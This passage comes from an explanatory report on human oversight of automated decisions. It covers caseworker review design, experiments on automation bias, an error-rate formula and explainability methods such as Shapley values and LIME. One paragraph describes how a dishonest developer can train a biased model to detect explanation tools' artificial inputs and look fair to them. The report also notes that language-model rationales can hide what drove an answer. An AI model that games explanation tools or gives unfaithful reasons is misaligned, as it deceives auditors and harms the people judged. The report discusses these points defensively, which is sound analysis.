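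The four conditions are a checklist for designing the reviewer's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a May 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues, judges oversight by its outcomes. That is a reason to keep measuring outcomes once the review is running, because a reviewer could meet every condition and still miss most errors.

### Designing the job

The reviewer has to act before the decision affects anyone. The Dutch data protection authority applied this principle to the automated selection of risky cases in October 2024 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It advised that public bodies may select cases this way without a specific law if they have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination in advance and repeat the assessment periodically. A person must then judge, through meaningful intervention, whether the selection should have consequences. The selection must not automatically cause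 other significant effects, and people must be able to find out that it takes place. A fraud flag that freezes a payment before a caseworker reviews the claim would not meet these conditions.

An office also has to decide which cases reach a person. The EDPS says the system should ideally hand over difficult ones, such as a claim where income records conflict with the declared income or where the claimant's hardship is undocumented. But it warns that systems often cannot assess their own limits. It would be safer to add fixed rules that send certain kinds of claim to a caseworker whatever the model's confidence.

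The order in which a reviewer sees things can affect her judgement. The EDPS says that letting her record a provisional view before she sees the system's output can reduce automation bias when the task is not urgent. A radiologist can easily do this by reading the scan before switching on the software's marks. It is harder for a caseworker whose queue contains only flagged claims, because she already knows that the system flagged each one. The office could mix in some unflagged claims, though this would add work. Screen design also matters, since even the colours can encourage hasty acceptance. Tools that explain the output can help or mislead, depending on how they work.

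A reviewer also needs the authority to override the system, and she must be able to use that authority without fear. When Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Staff who can override a system may still avoid doing so because they expect trouble if its recommendation later proves correct. An organisation should say in writing that a reasoned override will not count against the reviewer, even if it turns out to be wrong.

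Small administrative burdens can undermine that promise. The EDPS notes that reviewers may have to explain why they reject an output. If agreement takes one click and disagreement takes a form and a manager's signature, a busy reviewer has a reason to agree. Asking for a short reason for either decision would remove most of that difference and produce a better record.

Neither the AI Act nor the ICO's criteria specify how many minutes a case should take, because tasks vary. In the EDPS's example, a reviewer needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. An organisation can time experienced staff on a trial set of complete files, including difficult ones, before it decides how many cases to give each reviewer. Time pressure tends to make automation bias worse, so a target based on the easiest cases would weaken the review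 of difficult ones.

Training should cover what the system does, the reviewer's powers and the purpose of the review, including whether false alarms or misses do more harm in this setting. The EDPS also recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures, since research has found that seeing failures first-hand during training can reduce automation bias. Reviewers also need criteria for a good decision when no answer is clearly correct.

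AESIA suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether its users accept them. The Dutch draft contained a similar idea, which PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* compares to mystery shopping. Airport security already uses software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them. A benefits office using this method would need to ensure that a planted error could never stop a real claimant's payment.

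Finally, the organisation has to decide who can stop the system and what happens afterwards. Reviewers can set aside one output as part of an ordinary review, but halting the whole system affects every pending case. A caseworker who sees several similar false flags in a morning should know whom to call, and that person should have the power to suspend the model the same day. The office also needs a manual procedure for claims already in the queue. Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

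### A caseworker's review, before and after repair

Suppose a benefits office buys a fraud model and gives the caseworker a formal right to overrule it. When the model flags a claim, the payment stops immediately and the claim joins her queue under a red banner reading "high risk", with the score and the data the model used. She can confirm the flag with one click. To reject it, she has to write a justification and wait for her manager's approval. The office measures her by how many claims she closes. She has no time to call claimants and cannot open the payslips they have sent.

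This review fails on almost every point except the override button, which makes it look compliant. The system stops the payment before the reviewer is involved, so that decision is probably solely automated. She cannot consider anything the model missed, and her targets discourage her from trying. Even if she approves every flag, the records will show that a human reviewed every case.

In a corrected version of this review, the payment continues while the caseworker investigates. She first opens the whole file, including the payslips, and records whether she sees a reason for concern. The screen shows the flag, the grounds for it and the model's known weaknesses only after she has done this. She can contact the claimant, and she gives a short reason whichever way she decides. Stopping a payment requires a second caseworker's independent agreement, while clearing a claim does not. Her manager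 sets her caseload from trial timings and does not reward her for the number of claims she closes. If she and her colleagues find repeated errors, a named official can suspend the model without interrupting payments.

The second version costs more, and some fraud will continue for longer. The caseworker still knows that most claims in her queue carry a flag. But the office can now show what she looked at and why she decided as she did. According to the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, the data protection authority was concerned that human intervention after a risk selection was not always meaningful, or that the administration had not yet been able to show that it was.

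### When the reviewer takes the blame

If the first version of the review wrongly stops a payment, the record will show the caseworker's name and her click. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish, who calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but here the person protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

In a 1983 paper, before modern AI, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. She considered it impossible for the operator to verify in real time that the computer was following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

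Reviewers can be at fault too. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona struck and killed a pedestrian while the safety driver, who was supposed to supervise it, was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had kept her from acting in time. They also found that Uber's design did not do enough to ensure that she was supervising, a problem that punishing her alone would not have fixed.

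Regulators describe responsibility somewhat differently. AESIA reads the clause on automation bias as a reminder that final responsibility lies with the people who interact with the system, although elsewhere it refers more broadly to people at the provider and the deployer. According to PPC Land, the Dutch draft warned organisations not to shift responsibility for overseeing the whole process onto the assessor. The Dutch position fits the AI Act better, because Article 14 binds the provider, Article 26 binds the deployer, and neither places a legal duty on the individual reviewer.

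A caseworker can still face discipline under her employment contract, and a radiologist can still face a negligence claim, because the AI Act does not replace employment contracts or negligence law. Neither article expressly protects a reviewer from retaliation by her employer for overriding a system. A written job description can at least limit her responsibility to what she had the information, time and power to change.

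The office can use the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues to investigate a failure fairly. Before blaming the caseworker, it should ask whether she could see the missing payslip, had time to read it and could have restored the payment. The EDPS likewise recommends looking for root causes in the tools, procedures and alert thresholds. If the office hid the payslips and rewarded her for closing claims quickly, her replacement could easily make the same mistake.

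## How well people catch an AI system's errors

A reviewer with real authority, enough time and a full file can still make decisions worse. She will correct some of the system's wrong outputs, but she will also change some right ones, and the balance depends on three rates. Let e be the share of cases that the system gets wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong outputs that she corrects. The wrongful-override rate, w, is the share of the system's right outputs that she changes for the worse. The error rate after review is then:

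e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Here e(1 − c) stands for the errors she misses and (1 − e)w for the errors she adds.

### Why review can turn harmful as systems improve

Suppose a caseworker corrects 40% of a model's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. If the model is wrong about 20% of claims, it makes 200 errors in 1,000 claims. She corrects 80 of them and wrongly overrides 24 of the 800 correct outputs, so her review lowers the error rate from 20% to 14.4%. Her office then buys a better model that is wrong about only 5% of claims. If her rates stay the same, she corrects 20 of its 50 errors and wrongly overrides an average of 28.5 correct outputs, so her review raises the error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

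| System's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Right outputs spoiled per 1,000 cases | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 24 | 14.4% |
| 10% | 40 | 27 | 8.7% |
| 5% | 20 | 28.5 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 4 | 29.7 | 3.57% |

As a system improves, its reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to change wrongly. Review introduces as many errors as it corrects when e equals w/(c + w), which is about 7% for this caseworker. If the system is wrong on only 1% of claims, her review reduces errors only if she wrongly changes fewer than about one correct output in 250. The office might not notice if her review adds errors, because its decisions are still far better than they were with the old model.

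The formula counts all errors equally, although wrongly stopping an honest claimant's payment may do much more harm than missing a small fraud. A review that raises the total number of errors could still be worthwhile if it replaces serious ones with minor ones. The example also holds c and w constant, which is unlikely in practice. The mistakes that remain in a better system may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who trusts the system more may override it less often, whether the system is right or wrong.

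Few experiments report both how often people catch an AI system's errors and how often they object to its correct outputs. *EduPanel* (2026) comes close. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. If every objection had changed the result, review would have done more harm than good whenever the system's error rate was below about 18%. A second look at the objections might have saved many of the correct outputs, but the experts' doubts had little effect on what they did next. They revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right.

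### Experiments with teachers, students and professionals

Errors should be easiest to catch when a reviewer can find them using only the page in front of her. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version and 2 in the lenient version. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the rest that an AI system had.

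When the proposed grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After statistical adjustment, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

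The 22% figure is easy to overinterpret. A teacher who accepted the harsh grade unchanged would have been three points off, so teachers left much of an obvious error uncorrected, whoever they thought had made it. The AI label made their checking, already weak, somewhat weaker. The direction of the effect is worrying for a benefits office or a bank, where a harsh error means a wrongly stopped payment or a refused loan. The size of the effect may not carry over, because each teacher graded one invented exercise with no student's future at stake.

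In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment that tested whether reviewers stop the worst mistakes. The participants were 292 students at ETH Zurich, a technical university, who used short personal profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers made the advice from both sources almost identical.

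Students who could adjust the advice made the final predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant when the advice came from the model. They were less likely to adjust advice with large errors than advice with small ones, and when they did adjust advice with large errors, they tended to change it by less. The students had only a thin profile of each person they were judging and no special knowledge of them, whereas a loan officer with an applicant's payslips has more information. Reviewers who see only the same few facts as the model may have similar trouble correcting its errors.

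More information does not always help people catch errors. For *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge answers from GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Each person got 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, then saw the model's answer, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received research suggestions that the model had written to help people check its answer.

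The model was right 75% of the time. People with the research suggestions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, not a significant difference. Participants introduced roughly as many errors as they corrected. Their research also made them more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation, which is a poor inference for someone who doesn't know where to look. Domain experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions for items the model got wrong were likely to help a non-expert find the right answer.

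Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the experiment's factual questions, people did best when they exchanged few messages with the model. They probably answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy can raise accuracy without anyone checking the model, but it helps less as models come to know everything the reviewer knows. The new experiments tested only simple methods and used people without expertise, so they provide little evidence about specialists or more elaborate ways of checking.

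Professionals can also make the opposite mistake and distrust good advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the hiring and lending experiments that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran and the EDPS cites. The researchers had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to pay back in a game. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one person from each of several pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending to them. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had performed well or repaid more.

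About a third of the professionals chose without help from a model. Another third saw grades from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored both. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on them might lead to discrimination.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The fair model removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic model favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, and people who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The model's bias affected their choices even though they had been openly warned and had full power to override it.

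Yet the professionals gave the models little weight. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model every time, and as a group they earned no more with AI than without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals overrode the fair model in favour of applicants they already preferred, and they followed the generic model more often when its grades matched their preferences.

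The experiment does not show how often people caught errors, because the researchers did not mark individual recommendations as right or wrong. Adding up numbers is also a crude substitute for doing a job, and participants questioned how the researchers had chosen and weighted the applicants' characteristics.

### The pooled evidence

Because single experiments differ so much, researchers have tried to combine them. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decisions, while combinations did better at creating content. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both. This fits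 the formula, since a reviewer who knows more than the system has many errors to catch and can recognise them.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the team will keep adding new experiments. The first release contains 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

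The new analysis showed the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The two analyses cover different tasks, so the larger loss in the new one doesn't mean that people have become worse at working with AI.

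The relevant comparison depends on what the organisation would do otherwise. If a hospital's radiologists would otherwise read scans unaided, it should look at how much adding AI improves on people working alone. A benefits office that could let its model decide alone, if the law allowed it, should look at how much worse the decisions are when a caseworker is involved. Results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular organisation. The 2026 analysis also excluded simple predictive models, so it is a weak guide to credit scoring.

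### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias gets stronger when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment the EDPS describes, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

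The researchers in that experiment made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and a reliable system has the same effect in ordinary use. A caseworker who has checked 19 correct flags in a row has learned that checking rarely changes anything, and the twentieth flag looks like the others. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction. This is a sensible way to save time if confident predictions are usually right, but it means that confident mistakes get less scrutiny too.

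Even diligent people can struggle to catch the errors of a system that is more accurate than they are. In the In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI*, Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Johann Laux imagine a medical system that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the doctor and the system make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 26% of cases, and the system will be right in about 69% of those. A doctor who overrides the system whenever she disagrees will therefore usually be wrong. She needs some further sign that this is a case the system handles badly, such as a fact it never received.

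Time pressure is also a likely cause, though the four main experiments above did not vary it. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, points out in the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule. Goulas and colleagues leave open whether pressure and fatigue would make teachers defer more or fall back on their own judgement. More time alone would not solve the problem. Recchia's participants had about 20 minutes for each question, longer than most caseworkers or loan officers could give to one doubtful output.

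The remaining cause is selective distrust. People in the fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own information, one of the researchers told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists also underweight AI predictions. Such distrust can worsen both rates at once. For example, a loan officer who thinks young applicants are unreliable may accept a score that is too low for one young applicant and override an accurate high score for another.

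### Do the remedies work?

Some experimental evidence supports the EDPS's advice to let reviewers judge before they see the output. Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that laypeople and physicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first. Psychologists call measures like this "cognitive forcing" because they make people stop and think before accepting an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that such measures reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do.

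Forcing measures do not work everywhere. The same review reports that three of them failed to reduce bias in an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence risk, particularly among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Recchia's participants also recorded a view before they saw the model's answer, but this did not protect them from its errors. Most knew too little about surgery or Lojban to have good reason to keep their first view. Judging first probably helps most when reviewers could do the task themselves, as radiologists can.

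*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking people why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance. However, people found the most effective versions of these prompts frustrating and cumbersome. A caseworker who sees the same prompt 60 times a day may learn to click through it.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute report three experiments in a medical setting. They found that warnings could reduce the harm from biased advice, and that stressing the risk of error helped more than stressing the system's accuracy. In one experiment, 93% of people given information about errors later said they had noticed some, but so did 81.6% of people without it. Oversight also requires people to act on the errors they notice.

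General training in AI looks less promising. In a trial summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with the general public. The cadets followed incorrect advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9%, but the cadets were no more likely to follow correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't show why they followed incorrect advice less often.

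Telling reviewers which outputs to doubt may work better than telling them to be careful. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this on 72 physicians with AI training in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Each physician worked through six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious planted errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, which the researchers derived from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning. The result is encouraging, but the advice contained errors in half the cases, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If errors were rare, a larger share of the warnings would be false alarms. The ratings also shift part of the checking from the physician to other AI systems,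 which may make some of the same mistakes.

Another remedy is to tell reviewers how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Most of their experiments gave people no such feedback, and there is tentative evidence that people and AI performed better together in those that did. The Commission's professionals also asked for feedback, and EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is difficult in some jobs. A bank, for example, learns whether its borrowers repaid, but seldom whether an applicant it refused would have done so.

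Most of these tests measured whether people relied less on wrong advice, but an organisation also needs to know whether they rejected more of the right advice. Suppose a prompt raises the caseworker's catch rate from 40% to 60%, but also makes her more suspicious, so that her wrongful-override rate rises from 3% to 5%. If the system errs on 5% of claims, the error rate after review would rise from 5.85% to 6.75%, yet a trial that reported only the catch rate would show an improvement.

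### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) thinks that improving the reviewer's job leaves a larger problem unsolved. His paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but he argues that the evidence is against this. An agency can still point to the reviewer when it wants to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm. The policy therefore legitimizes the systems it was meant to restrain, and the agency and its vendor can avoid accountability for any harm.

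The claim about legitimacy has some support. At ETH, 66% of students chose the model over equally accurate human advice when they had to accept the result unchanged. The share rose by seven percentage points when they could adjust the result, although their adjustments did not help. Langer, Baum and Laux also report a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. If so, adding a human reviewer would make a system more acceptable to people even if it did not make the system safer.

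Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and give empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review those justifications democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the public approved. A benefits office would need something like an estimate of e, c and w before it bought a fraud model. The AI Act requires less, since it sets no minimum catch rate and does not put each system to a public decision.

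The proposal requires approval before adoption, but all three rates can change afterwards as the model, claimants and staff change. The proposal also suits public bodies better than banks, which have no electorate to consult. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend a partly similar shift, from relying on individual overseers to using a wider system that monitors outcomes and reviews overrides.

The evidence may be less bleak than Green suggests. The reanalysis of the 2024 meta-analysis attributes some of the pessimism to experiments that gave people no chance to learn, and Langer, Baum and Laux mention promising examples of oversight that reduced risk. These points only partly answer Green, because they show that reviewers could do better under good conditions, while he criticizes agencies that never check whether those conditions hold.

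A stronger reply is that review has purposes besides accuracy. Langer, Baum and Laux criticise the AI Act for concentrating on risk reduction, where the evidence for human review is weak, and neglecting the reviewer's role in helping people understand and contest decisions. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the Act, treats human involvement as "a normative and political choice" that a society might make even if machines could do all the overseeing. But a patient gains nothing from a doctor's review if the doctor can neither explain nor change the system's diagnosis, and the doctor's presence may lead the patient to trust the diagnosis too much.

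Human review may also be more likely to reduce errors if it covers only the decisions that people contest. A model that is wrong about 5% of all claims might be wrong about 20% of disputed claims, since people with a sound objection have more reason to complain. With the same catch rate and wrongful-override rate, a caseworker who would increase errors overall by reviewing every claim could reduce them by reviewing only the disputed ones. Her catch rate might even rise, because claimants can provide evidence that the model lacked, such as a payslip. This would help only people who know about the decision, understand it well enough to object, and have the time and confidence to do so.

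## Producing explanations for the reviewer

A caseworker who reviews only disputed claims must still judge whether the model got each one wrong. The usual way to help her is to show her why the model produced its output. If she sees that a fraud flag rests on a mistyped income figure, she can dismiss it. But for most complicated models, software can only approximate how the model reached its output, and experiments have had mixed results on whether such explanations help people catch mistakes.

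### What the provider hands over

Article 13 of the AI Act, in the European Commission edition, requires providers to supply instructions for use with every high-risk system. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce accuracy or put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Where appropriate, they cover performance for particular groups of people and the input data the system needs. A hospital buying mammography software should therefore learn how many tumours the software missed in testing and whether it performs worse for some groups of women.

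The instructions also cover the oversight measures, planned changes, maintenance and logs. The article is much less definite about explanation. "Where applicable", the provider must describe the system's ability to give information relevant to explaining its output, and must help deployers interpret that output. The article prescribes no method and does not expressly require an explanation for each case. Article 14, also in the European Commission edition, refers only to "the interpretation tools and methods available". A buyer who wants a particular kind of explanation should require it in the contract.

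### The main methods

The simplest option is a model that needs no separate explanation. A points scorecard adds or subtracts a fixed number of points for each fact about an applicant, so a loan officer can check the total by hand. But the developer has to find a short list of facts that predicts well, and a scorecard may miss patterns that a more complicated model would pick up.

For models that nobody can read in this way, developers add an explanation afterwards. With tables of data, such as credit files, the most common choice is Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory. The method treats the features (income, debts and so on) as players who produce the score together. It credits each feature with the average change in the score when that feature joins the others. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the value for feature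 i as:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The number of features is d, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The factorials make the result an average over all the orders in which the features could be added. The Shapley values of all the features add up to the difference between this person's score and the score with no features known. An exact calculation needs 2^d sets, more than a billion for 30 features, so software usually estimates the Shapley values. Because most models cannot run with missing inputs, the software also has to fill in the unknown features, often using values from a baseline such as an average applicant.

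LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many altered copies of a case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which facts the output is sensitive to near this case. LIME works with almost any model, but the explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original.

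A counterfactual gives a change, such as lower debts, that would have led to a different output. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) points out that Shapley values and LIME indicate why an applicant counts as high risk, but not which changes would be enough to alter that. Its method searches for the change that takes the least effort and rules out impossible ones, such as a lower age. The search takes extra computing, and someone has to decide what counts as possible. A counterfactual also lets a reviewer quickly see how close a case is to the cut-off.

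Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A radiologist can quickly see whether the software reacted to a lump or to a label in the corner of the film, but not which features of the coloured area resembled disease.

### One refusal and two baselines

Suppose a lender's model starts everyone at 500 points. It adds 30 points for each €1,000 of monthly income and 10 for each year of credit history, and subtracts 5 for each €1,000 of debt. It subtracts another 20 from anyone who owes more than €10,000 and has less than two years of history. The lender refuses applicants who score below 550. One applicant earns €2,000 a month, owes €12,000 and has one year of history. She scores 500 + 60 − 60 + 10 − 20 = 490.

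The lender first compares her with the average applicant, who scores 600. Her lower income lowers her score by 30 points whatever the other features are. Her debts lower it by 40 points if the calculation still uses the average applicant's three years of history, but by 60 if it already uses her own short history, because the extra penalty then applies. The calculation adds debts after history in half of the possible orders, so their Shapley value is the average, −50. By the same reasoning, her history lowers the score by either 20 or 40 points, and its Shapley value is −30.

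The lender could just as reasonably compare her with a typical accepted borrower, who scores 690.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Shapley value against average | Accepted borrower | Shapley value against accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,000 | €3,000 | −30 | €4,000 | −60 |
| Debts | €12,000 | €4,000 | −50 | €6,000 | −40 |
| Credit history | 1 year | 3 years | −30 | 10 years | −100 |
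| Score | 490 | 600 | −110 in total | 690 | −200 in total |

Debts are the main reason for the applicant's low score when she is compared with the average applicant, but they matter least when she is compared with the accepted borrower, where the main reason is her short credit history. Both calculations are correct, so a loan officer who sees only "main reason: debts" cannot tell which comparison produced it.

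LIME's fitted formula misses the extra penalty if the altered copies all have debts above €10,000 and less than two years of history. There are also at least three counterfactuals, because she would reach exactly 550 with an income of €4,000, debts of €4,000 or five years of history. An officer who could read the lender's rules would not need these methods.

### How explanations mislead

The baseline problem extends beyond invented lenders. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the baseline as a somewhat arbitrary choice that heavily influences the results. With a baseline of zero, two equivalent models get different explanations if the developer codes men as 1 in one model and women as 1 in the other.

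Developers often justify Shapley values with a proof that no other method satisfies certain desirable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that the idea can be applied in many ways with very different results, which makes the uniqueness meaningless in practice. When features are correlated, some versions credit features that the model never uses. For example, if software guesses a missing income from someone's postcode, the postcode can get credit for the effect of income. An officer might then wrongly suspect the model of judging people by where they live.

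Small changes in the data can also alter an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), which examines the SHAP software for Shapley values, gives the example of Ann, a 30-year-old whom a model wrongly refuses a loan. Replacing her exact age with the band "under 50" changes the explanation but not the refusal. A lender could make that change innocently, or to draw attention away from age. Simpler explanations can be less stable. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of Shapley values, the one that concentrated on the fewest features was the most sensitive to small changes in the input.

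A dishonest developer can also make a biased model look fair. LIME and many versions of SHAP test the model on artificial records, which are often unlike any real person's. The developer can train the model to recognise these records and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The software then reports harmless reasons for a biased decision. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a 2020 paper on this attack, *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, and another paper on manipulating counterfactuals. An authority that suspects discrimination should therefore compare real outcomes between groups rather than rely on the explanations.

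### Should the model be readable in the first place?

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that relying on such explanations is a mistake for serious decisions. A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. If an explanation matched the model in every case, she argues, it would be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reviewer does not know which. Rudin also finds that with meaningful, structured data, such as credit or criminal records, a careful developer can often get similar accuracy from a model that people can read. She suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well.

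One objection to using interpretable models is that they work better for tables than for images or free text. Nobody can write a points scorecard for the pixels of a mammogram. Rudin and others have built image models that compare parts of a picture with typical examples, but a hospital has a strong reason to use a black box if it finds more tumours.

Another reply is that people may not use a readable model well. In experiments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published in 2021, people who could see the workings of a simple model predicted its output better but were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

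Explanations of black boxes can also be useful before any reviewer sees the system. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes a model that seemed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the snow in the background, and pneumonia software for chest X-rays that also relied on spurious correlations. A developer who finds such a shortcut with a heat map can fix it, which is easier than relying on every radiologist to spot it.

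Rudin's argument is strongest for credit and benefits, where most of the data is in tables. A bank or benefits office could ask the vendor to build a readable model as well and report how much less accurate it is than the black box. If the difference is tiny, the black box is hard to justify. The experiments from 2021 are a reason to test the readable model with real reviewers too, but they do not justify using explanations that may be false.

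### When a language model writes the reasons

Having a language model explain its answer in fluent prose is not a reliable way around the difficulties with Shapley values, because the explanation is also generated text and may not state what drove the answer. A model might recommend investigating a claimant because of a foreign-sounding name and then cite irregular earnings as the reason.

Researchers test whether a model's rationale reflects how it reached its answer by changing one detail, such as a name or a hint in the question, and checking whether the answer changes. In several tests, the detail changed the answer but the rationale did not mention it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, acknowledge that earlier research found such explanations unfaithful to the model's decision, and therefore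 of little help in verifying its reasoning.

A rationale can still be useful as an argument about the case. If it mentions a shadow in the left lung, a radiologist can look for it, and if it mentions a gap in a claimant's payslips, a caseworker can check the file. Both are checking a statement about the patient or claimant, whether or not the rationale reflects how the model reached its recommendation. But good prose can discourage them from checking. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent rationales from GPT-4 came across as a sign of competence and prompted deference even when the recommendation was wrong.

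### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

The best-known test of explanations in medicine had discouraging results. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three of which came from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

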